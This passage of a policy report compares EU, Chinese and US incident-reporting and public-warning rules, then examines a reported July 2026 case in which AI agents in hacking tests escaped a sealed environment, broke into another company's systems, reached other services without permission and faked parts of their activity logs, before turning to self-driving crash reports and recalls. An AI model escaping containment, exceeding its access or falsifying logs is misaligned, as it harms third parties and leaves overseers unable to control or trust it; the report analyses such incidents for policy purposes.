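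The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a network, such as laptops, smart devices and phone apps. They must report severe security incidents to the authorities, along with any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are already exploiting. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), these duties began on September 11, 2026, more than a year before the law's design requirements take effect, and also cover older products still on sale.

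Unlike Article 73, the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to tell the people affected without waiting for an order. In the EUR-Lex text, a manufacturer that learns of the problem "shall inform the impacted users" and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must also tell them how to limit the damage. For example, if attackers hijacked an AI coding assistant to plant malicious software on customers' computers, the manufacturer would have to notify those customers. If it did not do so in good time, the national cybersecurity team could tell them instead. As under NIS2, officials may also inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so.

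This is the strongest duty in EU law to tell people about a digital danger, but it requires a notice to users, not a public warning. The manufacturer does not have to contact people who never used the product, even if their medical records were on a customer's infected computer. The law gives manufacturers 24 hours to tell officials but sets no deadline in hours for telling users.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | NIS2, Article 23 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
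|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Operator of an important service | Manufacturer of a connected product |
| First report to officials | 2, 10 or 15 days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must the company tell users? | Only if officials order it | Sometimes | Yes |
| Can officials tell the public? | Yes, and they must if the company fails to act | Yes, at their discretion | Yes, at their discretion |
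| Start date | August 2026 on paper, mostly December 2027 in practice | National laws due October 2024 | September 2026 |

### China's public warnings

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which Zhang and colleagues list as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Public warnings belong to the monitoring phase, when officials can see a danger coming.

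The law, revised in 2024, grades these warnings from blue, the lowest level, through yellow and orange to red, according to how urgent the threat is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. When a foreseeable disaster is about to happen or becomes more likely, local governments at county level or above must issue an alert and declare a warning period for the area. Broadcasters, phone companies and internet companies must carry the warning free of charge. China already uses the four-phase system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies.

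The duty to issue these graded alerts covers natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies, but not "social safety" incidents, which include terrorism, crime and financial shocks. Whether officials must warn people about an AI incident could therefore depend on how they classify it.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious harm to society and calls for emergency measures. It places incidents involving cybersecurity, network data and information security among accidents, alongside industrial and nuclear ones. If a malfunctioning AI agent threatened to shut down a city's hospital computers, officials would probably treat this as an accident and would have to warn people. If terrorists were directing the same agent, officials might call it a social safety incident,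 and the duty to warn might not apply, even though patients would be in the same danger.

When the risk of a cybersecurity incident increases, China's Cybersecurity Law requires government departments at provincial level or above to publish warnings and advice on how to avoid or reduce the harm. It also requires suppliers of network products and services to tell users about security flaws.

### How much of China's AI planning exists only on paper

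In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the national plan also lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". They reasonably infer that the authorities are taking catastrophic AI risks seriously, but the listing does not define an AI emergency or specify when a county government should warn people about one.

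The most specific document is a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity, unlike the emergency law's colours, which measure how urgent a coming threat is. The guide applies the four phases to companies, which should prepare before an incident, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically in real time, contain problems quickly, and review their response afterwards.

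The guide is a recommendation, so a company would not break the law just by ignoring it. TC260's broader AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, is also non-binding. Zhang and colleagues say that China's existing AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and that its mechanisms for emergency preparedness are underdeveloped. China's ability to warn people about an AI emergency therefore depends mostly on older laws written for other dangers.

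Other countries have not done much more. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The review also found clear gaps in emergency response.

### Should the state or the company do the warning?

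EU law mostly puts duties on companies and gives officials discretion, while China's emergency law requires officials to warn the public. The EU approach should be faster when the company learns of the problem first and can reach its users directly, as with a flaw in an app. It is weaker when the people at risk have no connection to the company. China's system is better suited to warning everyone in an area, because a county government can alert a whole district without knowing who uses which product.

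The main objection to China's approach is that it depends on local officials, who may not want to announce bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease that became known as COVID-19, for spreading false statements. Police withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died and central investigators had found it improper. Defenders can answer that a single official source avoids conflicting messages, and that a legal duty to warn gives the central government grounds to punish officials who hide a danger. But punishment comes afterwards, and Li's case suggests that the duty works poorly if other people cannot safely speak up when officials fail to warn the public.

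European companies can also keep quiet, and they have a financial reason to. EU law lets officials step in when a company does not tell its users, but officials can do this only if they know about the problem, which again depends largely on the company's report.

Companies complain that the European rules overlap. DLA Piper describes how an AI failure in a power grid or hospital could require reports under the AI Act, NIS2 and a third law on critical services, each to a different authority. The Commission's draft guidance encourages companies to handle these reports through thorough internal procedures. This may reduce the paperwork, but it doesn't establish which authority should speak to the public. The three authorities could each have part of the information and assume that another will issue the warning.

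The Cyber Resilience Act also faces a security objection. Manufacturers must often report a flaw before they have fixed it, so the EU's reporting platform will hold a list of unfixed flaws, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out. That list would be very valuable to attackers. The Commission has responded with rules that let a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries. The delay applies only to sharing among officials, so manufacturers must still inform users. A manufacturer worried about helping attackers would have to rely on the lack of a fixed deadline for informing users and perhaps on careful wording, since telling users to switch off a feature until further notice reveals less than describing its flaw.

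### Warning before harm or after it

Reports under the AI Act come too late to help the first people harmed, but they can still protect others if the same system is running elsewhere. If grid software destroyed a substation in Spain, a quick report could help operators in Poland who use the same software.

NIS2 and China's emergency law both allow action before harm occurs. NIS2 covers threats and incidents that could cause damage, and Chinese officials must act once a disaster becomes more likely. However, earlier warnings are more likely to be false alarms. China's colour-coded alerts offer one way to manage this, because officials can issue a blue alert on weak evidence and raise the level later. That works for typhoons partly because forecasters have decades of records showing how often a given kind of storm turns dangerous. Officials have no comparable records for AI agents, so an orange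 alert about one would be closer to a guess.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to focus on prevention. They compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses once a fire starts. They want China to require developers of the most capable models to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures at set thresholds. A regulator could use the same thresholds to decide when to prepare for an emergency, but not when to warn the public, because people could not act on the information.

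## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody was injured, but the incident is the best available check on the laws described above because both companies have published detailed timelines. Readers can use them to see who knew what on each day and whether any legal deadline had begun to run.

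### Early signs at OpenAI

By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for two months. In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces this to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. By May 26 some of them had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the software service, and it went down. While repairing it on July 5, staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control. They revoked the agents' credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response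 did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. On July 8 agents found another way onto the internet.

### From the attack to the announcement

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, made between early July 9 and the afternoon of July 13, according to the company's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents spent about two days preparing on other services and the rest of the time inside Hugging Face, so some accounts date the attack from July 9 and others from July 11. California claims in its lawsuit that the attack lasted until July 16, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Both companies say it ended on July 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16.

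Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was or which model it used. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still working out whether the intruder had accessed customers' data.

OpenAI, the company responsible for the break-in, then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's report dates this to July 17. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

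On July 19 an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's network, where agents were still breaking into internal systems. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. The companies realised they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on July 21.

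OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had been alerted. Both accounts can be true, because the July 19 alert was OpenAI's own but concerned OpenAI's network and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

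The Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* is also correct but easy to misread. About ten days passed between the weekend of the attack and OpenAI's confirmation, but for nearly all of that time OpenAI had not connected its agents with the attack.

### Who was at risk, and what they could do

Hugging Face's users were the people most obviously at risk. Many hold access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and some store private data on the platform. In its July 16 post, the company advised them to replace their tokens and check recent account activity, and promised to contact anyone whose data the attack had affected. The advice was sensible even though nobody yet knew who the attacker was, because a stolen token needs replacing no matter who has it.

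The post contained most of the information a warning should, but it was a public disclosure that reached only people who came across it. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed that would notify them of future incidents.

The damage to users turned out to be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. OpenAI's August report says agents also copied some private data into public datasets on the platform. If the data's owners had known this, they could have looked for the copies and asked for their removal.

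Other people at risk had little reason to read Hugging Face's blog. On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. The account holders also needed to change their credentials, and some may never have used either company's products.

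Everyone else had no action to take. A phone alert to all of San Francisco on July 21 would have gone mostly to people who had never visited the website involved.

### Starting the clocks on July 20

Suppose every law and proposal described above had covered this incident, and each deadline had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | July 21 |
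| New York and Illinois, ordinary report | 72 hours | July 23 |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 25 |
| Federal AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days | July 27 |
| California, ordinary report | 15 days | August 4 |

OpenAI made its public statement on July 21, six days before the federal bill would have required it to notify the Commerce Department and two weeks before California's ordinary deadline. Only the 24-hour rule would have set a deadline close to that date, and that rule applies when someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.

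Slow detection delayed the public warning far more than slow disclosure did. The campaign began on July 9, and OpenAI discovered it eleven days later, on July 20. The public learned of it the next day. A law requiring instant disclosure could have shortened the delay by one day.

The result changes if the federal bill's seven-day reporting period starts earlier. If it had started with the June 27 alert, a report would have been due on July 4, five days before the campaign began. If it had started with the July 5 discovery, the report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

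The bill's reporting deadline starts running when a company knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable incident has occurred. In June, OpenAI's staff were looking at agents that hacked during a hacking test. According to Infobae, California alleges that OpenAI mistook the activity for part of the evaluation. A company that makes this mistake in good faith will not think it has anything to report, so a shorter deadline doesn't help.

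### Would any law have required a report?

Only one of the three state laws, California's SB 53, was in force. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and there was none. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

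Arnold and Llerena thought the agents arguably met the condition about tests, since OpenAI meant to measure hacking inside a sealed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the condition about catastrophe was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

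Evidence of deception came out in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an outside review. According to Mission Local, the review found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This was the best evidence against the state's answer, which Snow had given about two weeks earlier. It might not have changed the outcome, since the condition about catastrophe would still have been in doubt. But the definition is awkward because a company has to settle difficult questions about an incident before it knows whether it must report it, and the report is supposed to help officials answer those questions.

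The injury requirement also makes reporting depend on luck. If the same agents had escaped in the same way but happened to get into a hospital's scheduling system, and a delayed operation had harmed one patient, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the agents' behaviour would have revealed the same danger.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference even if their laws had been in force.

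The federal bill would probably have covered the attack, because it lists models that gain unauthorised access. Its exception for behaviour that testers deliberately provoke does not apply to models in production use, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI could point out that its agents ran without the safeguards in paying customers' versions, but the model itself would still be in production use.

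The exception could have covered the other model, an internal prototype that did most of the damage. Much would depend on what the testers had "provoked", since they wanted the model to hack its assigned targets but not Hugging Face. If Congress wants to cover cases like this one, it could say that the exception ends as soon as a model affects anything outside the test. A company could more easily avoid reporting under the AI Kill Switch Act, which has the broader exclusion for structured testing mentioned earlier.

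European law worked better in this case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (published by LawAI), considers the attack reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did notify the European AI Office. Herbosch adds that OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, though the scope of the duty is unclear enough that this may not have been a violation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the European rules do not require an independent investigation either.

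Ordinary data protection law also applied, but to Hugging Face, the victim. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that British and EU rules require an organisation to report a personal data breach in the same way whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. If the agents had taken users' personal data, Hugging Face would have had to notify the authorities, while OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, would not.

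### What OpenAI and its critics say

OpenAI says the attack was unintended and that its agents were fixated on solving the test. It says it informed Hugging Face and the public within about a day of working out what had happened. It then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and allowed METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

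OpenAI also says that its newer monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the new procedure, staff who cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false should pause the activity. OpenAI tested the system on an incident whose outcome it already knew, which is weaker evidence than a record of catching new incidents. But if the claim is right, a law requiring such monitoring would have helped Hugging Face more than any reporting deadline.

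OpenAI has moved some way towards that position. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring models during training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Critics dispute how open OpenAI has been. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's brief update. Attorneys general from several states wrote to demand more transparency, including Iowa's Brenna Bird, who said OpenAI had managed a security test so badly that its tool attacked another company.

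OpenAI limited the scope of the outside review. Mission Local reports that the review covered only June 26 to July 13, although agents had been misbehaving since May. It also reports that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, praised the reviewers' work but said there was still an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when". OpenAI's own report, which was already out when he said this, answers part of that question, but OpenAI is an interested party.

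The strongest evidence for the critics comes from other incidents. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki site and RubyGems in May, and that OpenAI disclosed neither until outside researchers found it, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The speed of the July statement may be weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when no victim has already gone public. By July 20, Hugging Face had announced the attack and notified the police, and its staff knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet.

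### California's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK, OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public. The 80 cases were not necessarily all successful attacks, and some may have been minor, but the public can't tell which.

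Bonta claims in his suit that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The suit doesn't depend on SB 53's reporting rule. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he named, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently.

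Bonta alleges in the complaint that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, faster detection had not yet led OpenAI to intervene quickly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, which supports his complaint but is also a reason to have a rule that applies to all major labs. No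 court has ruled on the allegations.

This case offers mixed evidence for relying on lawsuits rather than reporting laws. Bonta extracted a number that no reporting law had produced, but it became public four months after the attack, as a total without a list. Hugging Face decided not to sue, and Nvidia agreed in September to buy it. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued partly because Hugging Face would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI says the nonprofit's suit is without merit.

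### What a duty to warn would have changed

Requiring OpenAI to warn the public would have changed very little for Hugging Face's users. The duty would have begun on July 20, when OpenAI knew what had happened, and the warning would have come at about the time OpenAI published a statement anyway. By then, Hugging Face's advice to users had been out for four days and the attack had been over for a week.

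A duty on Hugging Face could have saved more time. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection at about July 11. A rule requiring it to notify users within 24 hours would have moved the advice from July 16 to about July 12. The benefit might still have been small, because the intruder was still inside the system and could perhaps have stolen some of the replacement tokens too. Waiting until July 13 or 14, when the intruder was gone, would arguably have been better for users, and a sensible law would allow that delay.

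The early signs at OpenAI warranted an incident report to officials rather than a public warning. On July 6 the public could have learned only that some agents had misbehaved inside a company's network, and no one could have acted on that. An official with the same information could have asked why the tests were about to restart. The software's maker could also act on it by fixing the flaw and telling its customers, and OpenAI informed that company within a day.

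A new duty would have helped most in the less publicized cases, which involved accounts on other services. The account holders were not necessarily OpenAI's customers, so a rule about user notices might have missed them. A better rule would require a developer to notify, directly or through the hosting service, anyone whose account or data its agents have entered.

California also alleges that in June OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites. Infobae describes the databases as containing health information. If the databases held identifiable patient records, those patients would have had a reason to watch for fraud but no way to discover the danger themselves. The Australian authorities could warn the patients only if they had noticed the intrusion or OpenAI had told them.

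## Self-driving cars: public crash reports and recall notices

OpenAI could largely choose which of its agents' escapes to make public, but companies that make or run self-driving cars have much less choice about what they disclose. A federal order requires them to report crashes to the government, which publishes the reports under the companies' names. Federal law also requires them to recall vehicles with dangerous defects, including faulty software.

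### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs from June 2025 to April 2028. It binds only the companies NHTSA names, 106 of them as of May 2026. Some make or run automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in certain conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-known example. Others make Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

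A company must report a crash within five calendar days if its driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a person such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit something. A company that fails to report can be penalized up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

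These deadlines start earlier than those in the state AI laws. A company has "notice" of a crash once it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it hasn't checked the facts. NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification partly because checking would delay the reports (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). First reports can therefore be incomplete or wrong.

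NHTSA updates its public crash data monthly. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, readers can see the company, the model, the month, the road conditions, what the car hit and a written account of the crash. Companies may ask to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account. NHTSA keeps these confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. The written account matters most because without it a reader might learn that a car hit a cyclist in March but not whether the car had run a red light.

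Companies will file reports they know the public can read, even if, as some argue, they report more fully in private. NHTSA expects about 9,600 filings a year under this public system, including updates, though that number doesn't prove the filings are frank.

### What changed in 2025

Although the order survived, President-elect Trump's transition team recommended repealing it in December 2024 as "excessive" data collection, according to a Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Tesla, which had reported 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data, disliked the order and thought the figures could mislead consumers.

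NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it. It no longer requires companies to report the worst crashes within one day, or to report a crash merely because a driver-assistance car needed a tow, and it stopped collecting reports of many minor collisions. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the paperwork, down from 31,319. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised NHTSA for narrowing it and for doing little about underreporting.

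Tesla had a point about the figures. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Reuters, noted that it has more cars with driver assistance on the road than its rivals and collects more crash data from them. A manufacturer whose cars send back little data may never learn that its system was on during a crash, so it can report fewer crashes and look safer. NHTSA also doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate crash rates under the order. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. A resident who saw only the accident count would probably conclude, wrongly, that Waymo's cars were becoming less safe.

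### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet while attempting to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

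Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the one-day rule then required, but left out the dragging both in that report and in an update ten days later. It also showed reporters a video that ended before the car started moving again.

On October 3 Cruise staff also met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop and that nobody mentioned the dragging that followed. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the full recording show what happened, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Staff had not described the dragging aloud.

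The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. In the three weeks between the dragging and the suspension, Cruise kept running taxis that might drive on with a person underneath.

Cruise's fines were modest. It settled with California's Public Utilities Commission for $112,500 and with NHTSA for $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Losing its permits did the company far more harm. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

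A short deadline did not help in this case, because Cruise met it with an incomplete report. A second regulator with its own information exposed the omission. Requiring companies to submit the car's recordings with the report would make such an omission harder. States also may not see the full report. NHTSA says the law bars it from giving them the parts that a company has claimed as confidential, which can include the written account.

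### How a recall becomes a letter

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. A recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days, and NHTSA publishes the details. The manufacturer must also write to the registered owners within 60 days, describing the defect, the danger and the free repair.

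A recall letter is a sensible way to notify users of privately owned cars. An owner who learns that her car's lane-keeping software can steer into barriers can stop using the software until it is fixed. This can also protect her passengers and nearby pedestrians, who don't get a letter.

When a robotaxi is recalled, its owner is usually the company that already knows about the defect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers cars that might slow but not stop for flooded lanes, Waymo stated that it owned every affected vehicle. NHTSA (2026) still reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its letter to owners, although Waymo would be the only recipient.

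Passengers would be easy to warn because they book through an app. If Waymo's cars were having trouble with freeway construction zones, the app could warn them and offer a route on ordinary streets. An app warning would not reach pedestrians, road workers or children at bus stops.

### Waymo's recalls, 2025 and 2026

Waymo has filed at least five recalls since December 2025. In each case it changed or restricted its cars before it filed the recall.

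| Problem | What Waymo did first | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | Updated the software, November 2025 | December 10, 2025 |
| Driving into flooded lanes | Restricted operations in bad weather, by April 20, 2026 | May 6, 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Paused freeway trips, May 2026 | June 12, 2026 |
| Handling officers who direct traffic | Updated the software, by November 6, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
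| Driving in closed freeway lanes | Halted freeway trips, November 2026 | November 19, 2026 |

This order of events is mostly good for safety, because a company that owns its whole fleet can correct every car in days, whereas a car owner might leave a recall letter unopened. But it also means the recall usually describes a danger that the company thinks it has already dealt with. A passenger who read about flooded lanes on May 6 could do little with the information.

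The construction-zone recall left more people exposed. The incidents began in April, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo through San Francisco when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He said he told her they were going to die. If Waymo already knew about the earlier incidents, a notice in the app could have let them choose to stay off the freeway.

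Despite Waymo's correction, three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame in November, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", but it did not make the order public until November 17. The order already protected Californians by then, but Waymo also ran freeway trips in other states and announced a halt there only that week. If those trips had continued in the meantime, passengers in Phoenix would not have known about the California regulator's finding. The two recalls that followed covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

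The freeway incidents that prompted the ban involved no collisions, so Waymo did not have to report them under the crash-reporting order. The order also does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism", meaning a warning to the agency itself, and companies have to report only after a crash. NHTSA relies on sources such as complaints and press reports to learn about other incidents.

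A public warning would have been most useful for the incidents in which Waymo robotaxis ran school bus stop signs. Waymo said in its recall report that every car had received the new software, and a parent who read this in December 2025 could reasonably have stopped worrying. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The cars were still on the road, and families could have acted on a warning. Schools in Austin and Atlanta, where investigators had documented violations, could have told children to wait until every car had stopped and asked bus drivers to check before letting them cross.

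### When small failures add up

No single missed bus sign would justify alerting a city. Officials need some way to tell when a string of them has become serious, and raw counts are a poor guide, because they also rise when companies add cars or journalists take an interest. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a method from epidemiology. Health agencies early in the COVID-19 pandemic could not count cases accurately, so they judged which phase an outbreak had reached and matched their response to it. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident:

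1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed.
2. *Rare occurrence*: incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents grow faster than use of the system, and no effective controls exist.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate settles at a high level.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
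6. *Rare and mitigated*: incidents are few and mild because controls work.

A type of incident can also move backwards, for example when a fix stops working.

Abraham and colleagues first tried to assign the phases using statistics alone. They had a model classify each month from 75 self-driving incidents that the press covered between 2014 and early 2025, then did the same with the collision reports that companies must file with California's DMV. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Press coverage was therefore almost no help in identifying the phase that the mandatory reports indicated. News reports also appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, so a government that relied on them to spot a pattern could be half a year late.

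They conclude that a panel of self-driving experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They did not recruit a panel, but tried out the reasoning themselves. Leaving out Tesla's human-supervised cars, they picked three turning points from press reports: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of these bracket the riskiest period in the official data. But they already knew what had happened to Cruise, and they concede that the turning points mark changes in how much the cars were driving, not in how dangerous each mile was. No one has yet tested whether independent experts would agree on a phase while events were unfolding.

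The paper recommends that governments watch passively while incidents are absent or rare, and send investigators when incidents are increasing rapidly or have become endemic without controls. It leaves the exact thresholds to later research and does not propose a trigger for public warnings, but its phases could form part of one. A regulator might warn people when a type of incident keeps happening at the same rate after the company has declared it fixed, provided that the cars are still operating and people can protect themselves. Regulators might have found that the school-bus incidents met that test well before November 2026, but only if someone had counted how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses. Twenty violations in a thousand encounters would call for a different response than twenty in a million. The federal order does not require companies to report either the violations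 or the encounters.

A warning matters less where a regulator can stop the danger, as California did on its freeways. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, fake recordings of real people, which anyone can make with tools that thousands of users have copied. They estimate that deepfake incidents became endemic in March 2022 and stayed so for the remaining 43 months of their data. With deepfakes, there is no fleet to ground and no manufacturer to issue a recall, so the public's precautions matter more, such as hanging up when a relative calls urgently asking for money and calling back on a known number.

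## Radiation warnings at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

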